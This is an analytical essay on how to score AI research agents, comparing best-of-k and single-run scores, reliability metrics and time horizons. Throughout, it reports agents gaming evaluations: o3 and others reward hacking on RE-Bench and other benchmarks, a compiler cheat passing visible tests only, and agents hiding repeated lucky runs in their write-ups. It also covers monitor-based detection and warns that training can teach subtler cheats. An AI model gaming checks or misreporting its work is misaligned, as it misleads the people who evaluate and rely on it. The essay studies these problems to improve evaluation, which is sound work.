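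These rates include failed attempts to cheat, but only successful cheats raise a best-of-k score. On a RE-Bench task about optimising a kernel, METR detected successful cheating in 5 of o3's 24 runs, according to OpenAI's summary of the evaluation. At that rate, the best of 16 runs would be a cheat 98% of the time.

METR paid human experts more for higher scores, but it knows of only one case where an expert cheated the way o3 did, plus rare cases of simpler cheating such as starting the clock late. Undetected cheating therefore inflates agents' scores much more than human scores.

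METR used two methods to find suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, staff looked for unusually high scores and read those runs. In the three groups of tasks where they found cheating this way, they read every run and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. This method doesn't work on HCAST, which caps scores at 1 and often gives only a pass or a fail, so METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the records of those runs and report suspected cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

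To compare the methods, METR applied both to a set of RE-Bench runs by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five real cases of cheating. The high-score method caught three and the model caught four, with two caught by both. If the two methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate puts the total at six (3 × 4 / 2), which would mean that both missed one case. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and both methods would probably miss a subtle cheat with an ordinary-looking score more often than this calculation assumes.

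The high-score method works better for best-of-k than these numbers suggest, because a cheat with a low score can't be the best run. The danger is a cheat that gives a poor program a high but still plausible score.

METR says it regularly checks for successful cheats and excludes them from its reported scores, though it may miss some. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) notes that when METR evaluated o3, it found reward hacking in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those seven would have put o3's score well beyond expert performance.

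### Rates measured in 2026

More recent studies of machine learning tasks report cheating in anywhere from about 3% to more than half of runs. The studies differ in how tempting they make it to cheat and in what they count as cheating.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three artificial prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the visible score but doesn't work on hidden data. Across seven agents, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. But more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, and its rate among the rest was 46.8%. Five of the seven agents cheated in more than half of their runs, so reporting an agent's median score instead of its best would often still mean reporting the score of a run that cheated.

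Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, simulated a user who keeps asking for a better score, for up to 30 rounds. The agents had the answers to the visible evaluation data in their workspace. They exploited those answers in 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), including at least one run on each of the 34 tasks. Stronger agents did it more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between ability and cheating after five rounds. If this pattern holds for newer models, best-of-k scores will become less trustworthy as agents improve, unless screening improves too.

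Without such pressure, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a much lower rate. They had three agents, each on two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs per combination. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, but these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Without those 10 runs, the best score falls from 0.829 to 0.770, while the gap between the highest and lowest of the six combinations' mean scores barely changes, from 0.0098 to 0.0095.

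The median best-of-10 score also changes little, from 0.7565 to 0.7548, because ten runs drawn at random include one of the top seven only about a fifth of the time. But with about 31 runs per draw, more than half of draws would include one, and the median best-of-k score would come from a run that broke the rules.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a system rewrite a research agent's code for eight days and keep the changes that raised the agent's score on hidden data. They then tested versions of the agent on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster kernels that they had not used to choose the changes. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the last one. An agent that people had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

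These percentages are shares of 38 pairs, not of runs. Each pair consists of a kernel and a program that trains a neural network with it. Srikanth and colleagues averaged speeds over three runs and counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster when tested alone but lost over half of its speed-up, or crashed, inside the training program. So the rate fell from 21 of the 38 pairs to 12. The last version beat the human-built agent by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. The definition also includes kernels that an agent wrote in good faith but that don't work well in real use. This hardly matters for a best-of-k score, because either kind of kernel can win with a speed-up that the user won't get.

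*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later produced a cheat that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search software kept the cheat instead of the compiler because its visible score was higher. Such deliberate cheats were rare on the benchmark. Most programs that did worse on the hidden tests had ordinary faults, such as features that worked separately but not together.

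### Zero, delete or repair

An evaluator who finds a cheat has three main options: score the run as zero, delete it, or repair the task and run the agent again. All three require a rule for what makes a run invalid. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) sensibly counts a run as invalid only if the shortcut materially caused the credited result, so a run that could have used a shortcut but didn't is still valid.

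The agent's intention shouldn't affect this decision. METR excluded one task from a count of cheating because models often used forbidden operations on it, and METR couldn't tell whether they were trying to raise their scores or had forgotten the rule. Either way, scores from runs that broke the rule aren't comparable with scores from runs that followed it.

For the invented agent whose cheats score 3, the choice has these effects:

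| Treatment of cheats | Mean, 5% cheat | Best of 16, 5% cheat | Mean, 50% cheat | Best of 16, 50% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the recorded score | 0.44 | 2.05 | 1.65 | 3.00 |
| Score as zero | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Delete the run | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

When 5% of runs are cheats, removing them matters far more than how the evaluator removes them. At 50%, scoring cheats as zero halves the mean but lowers the best-of-16 score by only 0.11, because about eight honest runs remain to choose from.

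Scoring a cheat as zero counts it as a wasted attempt, which it is for a user who rejects it. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did this when it estimated the length of tasks o3 can complete. Deleting the cheats instead estimates how well the agent does when it works honestly, but hides the wasted attempts, as dropping crashed runs does. At a 50% cheating rate, getting 16 honest runs takes 32 attempts on average. Deletion also leaves fewer runs to estimate from. If 5 of 24 runs are cheats, deleting them raises the top honest run's weight in a best-of-16 score from 67% to 84%.

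Neither option works when nearly every run is a cheat. On the task where o3 always cheated, scoring the cheats as zero would make both the mean and the best-of-k score 0, and deleting them would leave no score. An agent that cheats may still be able to do the job, so a zero could make a dangerous model look harmless. Evaluators need to repair the task to find out what the model can do.

One fix is to restrict what the agent can read or change. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tests this on machine learning tasks by locking the evaluator and limiting file access. It records tampering with the evaluator separately from leaks of test data, which is useful because locking the evaluator doesn't prevent leaks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend keeping the evaluation answers behind an interface that returns only a score, much as AIRA2 does.

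Changing the instructions is easier but unreliable. METR tried four added instructions on RE-Bench's Optimise LLM Foundry task, with 20 runs each. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research. In a replication from a December 2025 BlueDot project sprint, o3 cheated in all ten runs on this task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues reduced exploitation from 100% to 8.3% by explicitly forbidding it. In Prasad and colleagues' study, a general warning about invalid shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. No wording has worked everywhere, so an evaluator still has to screen the new runs.

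If the repair succeeds and the runs where the agent used to cheat now resemble the honest ones, the invented agent gets a mean of 0.30 and a best-of-16 score of 0.83, this time from only 16 attempts. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, both scores will be lower. The evaluator should rerun all the attempts, not just the cheats, because the repair may also affect honest work. If the repair makes the task harder, the evaluator may also need to collect new human scores, which is expensive when each one takes an expert eight hours.

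For most evaluations, it is reasonable to score cheating runs as zero by default and report how many there were. Where cheating is common, repairing the task and scoring agents on the repaired version is worth the extra work.

### A user has to screen too

A company that runs an agent 16 times to get the best program has the same problem. It should check the runs from the highest score down until one passes. If every cheat outscores every honest run, this takes about two checks on average at a 5% cheating rate, but about ten at the 57% rate in Prasad and colleagues' study.

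An imperfect check still leaves substantial risk. If 5% of runs cheat and the check catches 80% of those cheats, 1% of runs are cheats that would pass. The program the company ends up with is then a cheat about 15% of the time.

Discounting high scores doesn't help if the candidates stay in the same order. The last agent version in Srikanth and colleagues' experiment discounted high scores to guard against lucky ones, but this never changed which candidate the agent chose.

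Testing on hidden data catches some cheats. On Prasad and colleagues' two tasks that involve predicting a number, the median increase in error from visible to hidden data was 1.005 for reward hacking runs and 0.012 for the rest. This comparison is partly circular, because the judges who decided which runs were reward hacking could see the hidden scores. Most of the other runs also did slightly worse on hidden data, so only a large gap is a warning sign.

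The same kind of check would have worked badly on the flight-delay task, where flagging runs whose visible score was much higher than their hidden score would have excluded two valid runs and missed two that broke the rules. None of the rule-breaking runs used the hidden test, and some may actually have predicted better because they used more data than the rules allowed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the rule-breaking runs by tracing how every delivered program used its data, then reading each suspicious case.

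They also measured how much a user gains by rejecting invalid runs and keeping the best of the rest. With three attempts, at least one was valid more than 99.8% of the time, and the median score was 0.0081 higher than with one attempt. Once the invalid runs were gone, choosing by the visible score worked almost as well as oracle selection, so screening was enough to make best-of-k useful in practice on this task.

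Screening out cheating runs may get harder. METR found o3's cheating fairly easy to recognise, partly because the model often described what it was doing. But METR warns that training a model against the cheats a monitor catches can teach it subtler ones. The overall cheating rate could then fall while the rate of undetected cheats stays the same or rises. Only the undetected cheats can still affect the best-of-k score after screening.

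## How to measure what one run will deliver

A user who can run an agent only once wants to know what that run will probably achieve and how badly it might go. An average success rate gives only part of this information, because very different agents can have the same average.

### Two agents that both average 50%

Suppose agent A solves half of a benchmark's tasks every time and never solves the other half. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task.

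| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@4 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| pass^4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Agent B's figures are 1 − 0.5^4 for at least one success in four attempts and 0.5^4 for four successes in a row. Agent A's score is the same on both measures as on a single run.

One run per task can't distinguish these agents, because both pass about half the tasks. A second run shows the difference, because agent A repeats its first result on every task, while agent B does so on only half of them.

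Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so "always" means six times out of six. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task passes all six runs 53% of the time, so GPT-5 probably has a real chance of failing some of the tasks it "always" solved.

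### What each summary hides

The mean suits a user who will do many runs and cares about total output. It hides the difference between agents A and B.

The median can miss frequent failures. If an agent's good runs all score 0.5 and its bad runs all score 0, the median is 0.5 whether 10% or 40% of the runs are bad.

A low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, is roughly the score that nine runs in ten will match or beat. It can't distinguish between agents that fail on more than 10% of runs. If crashes score 0, an agent that crashes on 15% of runs and one that crashes on 45% both have a 10th percentile of 0. It also doesn't measure how bad the worst tenth of runs are, which matters if a bad run can delete data.

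Pass^k gives no credit for partial progress, so a run that completes nine of ten subtasks counts the same as one that completes none. It can also make an agent look more dependable than it is on a typical task. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the coding agent with a 34.4% success rate had a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to solve every issue, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%. Most of the 15.5% must therefore come from easy issues that it solves nearly every time.

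Best-of-k scores can hide a poor scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, with two scaffolds at temperature 0. It solved 63.8% of issues per run with one scaffold and 35.4% with the other, so a user with one run would lose nearly half of the successes by using the weaker scaffold. Five attempts raised the weaker scaffold's score to 60.3%, and an evaluator who looked only at pass@5 could miss most of that loss.

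### How many runs a reliable estimate takes

Bjarnason and colleagues made ten passes over the 500 issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 had the widest gap, with results from 60.6% to 66.6%. A developer who ran it ten times and published the best pass would report a score almost 3 points above the mean, and readers would mistake this best-of-10 score for a single-run score.

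Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread, and it cut the success rate of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds.

To compare two agents, an evaluator needs enough passes to tell a real difference from noise. If one pass has a standard deviation of σ and the true difference is δ, the number of passes per agent is about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

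This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes nine passes per agent, or 4,500 runs over 500 issues, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes.

That many runs is practical for short coding tasks but not for most machine learning research. One pass over MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and the ScienceFlow results imply a σ of about 2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take 16 passes per agent, or 28,800 GPU-hours, which is more than three years on one GPU.

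Precise results for a single task also take a lot of compute. Suppose each run takes a day of GPU time and succeeds half the time. Six runs leave a 95% margin of error of about 40 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 runs. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, an evaluator needs to see 29 successes in a row, or 299 for a success rate of at least 99%.

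The number of runs needed also depends on the summary statistic. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, estimating the mean to within 0.1 takes about 35 runs, the median about 54, and the 10th percentile about 100. An evaluator who reports a 10th percentile from three or five runs is reporting something close to the worst run.

An evaluator can save runs by running every task a few times, then spending the rest of the budget on tasks with mixed results, because tasks that an agent always passes or always fails add no noise to its average. More tasks with two or three runs each are usually better than many repeats of a few tasks, because repeats can't correct for an unrepresentative set. If an evaluator drew seven tasks at random from a large pool, agent A's score would have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and no number of repeats would lower it.

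### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three runs per task on each of two scaffolds. They grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. The results with the standard scaffold were:

| Time for a person | Mean success rate | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
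| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Longer software tasks were much harder for the models, but longer document tasks were not. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of actions therefore seems to matter more than the time a person would take.

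Khanal and colleagues say that reliability falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. The drop from short to medium tasks fits this claim for some models, but the average success rate didn't fall between the two groups of longest tasks. Limits on steps and tokens may also have stopped some longer runs before they finished.

Khanal and colleagues also report that the strongest models' results vary more on long tasks than on short ones, and treat this as a sign of capability. But their measure compares variation between tasks, not between runs of the same task. For pass-or-fail results, it also depends almost entirely on the success rate p, because the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which by itself multiplies this variance by 2.4,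 close to the reported factor of 2.6. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how consistent the models are from run to run.

Their comparison of rankings is more useful because it shows that a single-run score on short tasks can be a poor guide to single runs on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but ranked fourth on the longest, at 66.7%.

Errors also seem to become more common as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, found that the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered after their first error. Multiplying a constant success rate per step, as in the earlier ten-step example, can therefore overestimate the chance that a run succeeds if the rate comes from the start of a run.

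Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* follows 15 agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench and a set of general research questions called GAIA. It scores them on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Its measure of consistent outcomes on a task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. Agent A gets 1 on every task. Agent B should get 0, but with four runs per task it would average 0.25, because four runs often split unevenly by chance. Comparisons between agents are therefore only fair if they have the same number of runs.

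A consistency score is only useful alongside a success rate, because an agent that always fails also gets 1. The tracker's least accurate agent (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate agent (80.0%). The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%.

The Princeton group concludes that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A better average may therefore not bring better consistency. The comparison between the two rates of improvement is rough, however, because the overall reliability score combines several measures on which even weak agents do well. It ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Neither benchmark involves machine learning research.

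### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizon is a single-run measure in units of human working time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. The agent's own working time isn't counted, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

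tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring success four times in five instead of half the time therefore cuts the length of the task by a factor of 5.5.

METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so these two points determine the rest. Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The curve implies a success rate of 26% on eight-hour tasks and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

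The horizons of newer models are much longer and much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

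*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is a METR update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, so a single run on such a task would have a substantial chance of failing.

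Estimates of the 80% horizon differ greatly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, a figure extrapolated from other benchmark scores rather than measured by METR. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work, which would put OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

The horizons are based on how long tasks take humans, and those times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between human experts would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any model's exact horizon.

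The 80% horizon has another weakness for models like GPT-5. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which is in the range where difficulty barely changes with length, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon a lot.

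Neither horizon gives the chance of success on a particular task. Near GPT-5's 50% horizon, some tasks were certain successes, some were certain failures, and others were unpredictable. A user who knows which kind of task they have can predict the result of one run much better than they could from the horizon alone.

### Single runs approach the ceiling on RE-Bench

RE-Bench's tasks are part of the time horizon suite, so METR's run logs also contain single-run results for them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the share of runs that passed:

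| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| o3 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 |

The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be noise. The exact rate for Opus 4.6, 0.9744, matches 38 passes in 39 runs. With so few runs, its true pass rate could still be as low as about 87%.

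The page doesn't give the score that counts as a pass, which makes the rates harder to interpret. The pass mark is probably close to human performance, since METR uses these results to compare agents with people, but that could mean the experts' eight-hour average of 0.64 or the reference solution's score of 1. An agent that scored 0.8 every time would pass every run if the mark were 0.64 and none if it were 1. METR's reviewers also re-score runs in which the agent cheated, so a low pass rate may partly reflect cheating.

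When single runs nearly always pass, extra attempts have little left to add. Pass@k can't exceed 1, so its lead over the single-run rate p can't exceed 1 − p. For Opus 4.5 this leaves room for a gain of up to 38 percentage points, and for Opus 4.6 less than 3. If each model had the same chance on every task, the scores would be:

| Model | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
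| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If all the variation were between tasks, as with agent A, the three scores in each row would be equal. The true values lie between these extremes.

Pass^k converges more slowly than pass@k. Under the same assumption of equal chances, 16 runs by Opus 4.6 would all pass 66% of the time. A 97% success rate may therefore be too low for a user who needs a long series of jobs to succeed, even though it is high for a user with a single job.

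The convergence also depends on having a pass mark. Two agents can pass every time and still differ greatly in how far they exceed it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a fine-tuning script, a task similar to RE-Bench's Optimise LLM Foundry. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. These models still differ on a continuous score, and the best of several runs can still be well above the average.

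Harder tasks also widen the gap between best-of-k and single-run scores again when runs are graded pass or fail. If every run has the same chance of success, the gap between pass@4 and the single-run success rate is largest, at 47 percentage points, when a single run succeeds 37% of the time. With 16 attempts, the gap peaks at 78 points, when a single run succeeds about 17% of the time. The choice between the two scores will therefore matter a great deal again if evaluators replace solved tasks with ones that agents only occasionally solve.

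METR is already moving to tasks with more room for improvement. METR (2026) based its view of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. The November update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. On a task that hard, even the best attempt fails, so the best-of-k score is as low as the single-run score.

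## Which score predicts usefulness in real research

A best-of-k score doesn't subtract anything for extra attempts, but in real research each one takes money to run and time to check. When both are counted, the best number of attempts is often small. The most useful forecast is then the true score of the run a user would pick after that many attempts, minus the money and time spent on them.

### Charging for each attempt

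Let c be the cost of running and checking one attempt, in the same units as the score. Subtracting it from the selection formula gives the net value of k attempts:

$$V(k) = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\, m(k) - ck$$

To put c in units of score, the user needs a price for the score. If a program that matches the human expert (a score of 1 on the RE-Bench scale) is worth $5,000 to a laboratory, then a cost of $100 per attempt is 0.02. For the earlier invented agent, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.3, the net values at this cost are:

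| Attempts | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.374 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.374 |
| 8 | 0.567 | 0.354 |
| 16 | 0.510 | 0.245 |

At ρ = 0.5, the user should stop after four or five attempts, and 16 attempts are worth less to the user than a single attempt. The agent's best-of-16 score of 0.83 is more than three times what those 16 attempts are worth to the user. Even with perfect selection, the user should stop after eight attempts.

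After k attempts, another is worth its cost only if ρσ(m(k+1) − m(k)) exceeds c. The second attempt adds the most, 0.56ρσ, so if an attempt costs more than that, the user should make only one. In the example, this limit is 0.085, or $425.

The model assumes value rises in proportion to the score, but someone who needs an exceptional result should make more attempts. If this agent's scores are normally distributed, a single run has about a 1% chance of scoring above 1, and 16 runs have a 15% chance of producing at least one score that high. If beating the expert is worth a million dollars and anything less is worth nothing, 16 attempts at $100 each cost $1,600 and have an expected return of about $150,000.

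METR has proposed a measure that includes costs directly, called the "expenditure horizon". It is the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated from interviews and an AI judge that each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The resulting horizons were $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement cost people only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

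METR also suggests that running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if one run beats a human for $1,000, because agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run would then mostly find what the first one did. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw something similar in ResearchGym. In more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every method the agent proposed combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing important parameters. The methods had different names but were minor variations on one idea. Restarting such an agent probably won't produce a different idea, though it gives the agent another chance to carry out the same one well.

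### Three kinds of work

The cost and quality of checking differ greatly between kinds of research. In the table, only the check varies; the agent is the same and the running cost stays at 0.02. The numbers are invented, but the ordering should be realistic.

| Work | ρ | Cost of a check | Best number of attempts | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 1 | About 0 | 8 | 0.57 |
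| Tuning on noisy validation data | 0.5 | About 0 | 4 or 5 | 0.37 |
| Judging whether an idea is sound | 0.5 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.31 |

A single unchecked run is worth 0.28 in all three cases. Repeated attempts therefore double the value of the kernel work but add only about a tenth to the value of the third kind.

For kernels, a best-of-k score predicts usefulness well if k is the number of attempts the user would pay for and the evaluator has removed cheats. Timing a program is easy, but confirming a small speed-up takes many runs. METR did at least 40 re-runs of every NanoGPT program with a claimed improvement. A real speed-up can still be unusable. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun thought about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to merge, but these accounted for only about 60% and 50% of the models' speed-ups, respectively. The maintainer rejected changes such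 as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target, because they were too specific to this contest.

For tuning on noisy validation data, the self-selected score best predicts usefulness. The evaluator should measure it on fresh data, with the same number of attempts the user would make.

Spending money on better checks can raise the expected true score more than spending it on more runs. Suppose each extra check of a program costs 0.005 and its errors are independent of those in earlier checks. Four runs with four checks each then cost 0.14, the same as seven runs with one check each, but give an expected true score of 0.53 instead of 0.50. This advantage shrinks or disappears if the checks share the same errors. METR similarly instructed its agents to explore ideas with a few timing runs and confirm the promising ones with eight.

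Deciding whether a new idea is sound is much more expensive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked experts to grade papers written by agents, and report that such in-depth grading takes days. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, two working days cost $2,400. The agents spent less than half of their $3,000 allowances for model use, so grading probably cost about as much as the research, even including the agents' GPU time.

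Expert judgement is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If the other half reflected quality perfectly, ρ would be 0.71, and three would still be the best number of attempts in the table's last row. If ρ were 0.3, even a second attempt would not be worthwhile. A single-run score, judged by people who know the question well, is therefore the best forecast for this kind of work.

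### When nobody notices a bad result

A bad run wastes only the resources spent on that attempt if the user throws it away, but it can waste much more if the user believes the result and builds on it.

Suppose nine in ten of an agent's runs are good and worth 0.4 each, and the tenth contains a hidden mistake. If the user always spots the mistake, the average run is worth 0.36. If the user never spots it, and each mistake ruins later work worth 5, the average run is worth −0.14. The median and the best of several runs are 0.4 in both cases. Unlike those two scores, the 5th percentile reveals the problem, so a low quantile matters most when mistakes do a lot of damage and are hard to see. A check that caught 80% of the otherwise unnoticed mistakes would raise the average from −0.14 to 0.26, so it would be worth buying at up to 0.4 per run, which is 20 times the cost of a run in the earlier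 examples.

Work of this kind is common in AI research. METR notes that some improvements to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model, may not show their real effect until a lab has spent millions of dollars on a large training run. A wrong conclusion from a small experiment could waste that money.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. A researcher asked an agent to repair a program that matches photographs to three-dimensional scans, because its training had stopped working. Two runs got training working again, but only one kept to the method in the paper that the program implements. The other changed how the program computes coordinates, how it labels overlapping regions, and both parts of its training loss. A researcher who checked only whether training had resumed would have accepted both runs, and might have published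 results for a method that the program no longer used.

The evaluator needs many runs to measure a low quantile of an agent's scores, and a scoring program misses mistakes that its tests don't cover. A practical alternative is for the evaluator to have experts read a random sample of the runs that the agent reported as successful, and to publish the share with serious mistakes.

### Agents on open research questions

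Most of the benchmarks discussed so far give the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent a method. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a new way to train a language model after pretraining. It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

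GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the methods were compared at similar training times. A more generous comparison would give it 35%, but that ignores how much slower its method made training. Sol seems to have got its improvement by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

Both agents inflated their results the way a best-of-k score does, by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A user who trusted the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result and remove the gains that came from luck, so the final judgement depended on people as well as on the benchmark scores.

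Owen and Bye describe 15% as the models' best result and give one headline result for each model, so their study is better evidence of what these agents could achieve than of how much their results vary. Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data did better but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents evidently still had difficulty carrying out a known idea, as well as thinking of a new one.

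Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger part of the research process. They took the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked an agent to answer each one and write a paper. One question was about controlling the "personas" of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model has changed. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, including a 24-hour extension. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

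Both were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did the engineering itself, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken GPU machines, and had help with only one software bug. Its judgement was the weak point. It started with ideas close to the original paper's, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours.

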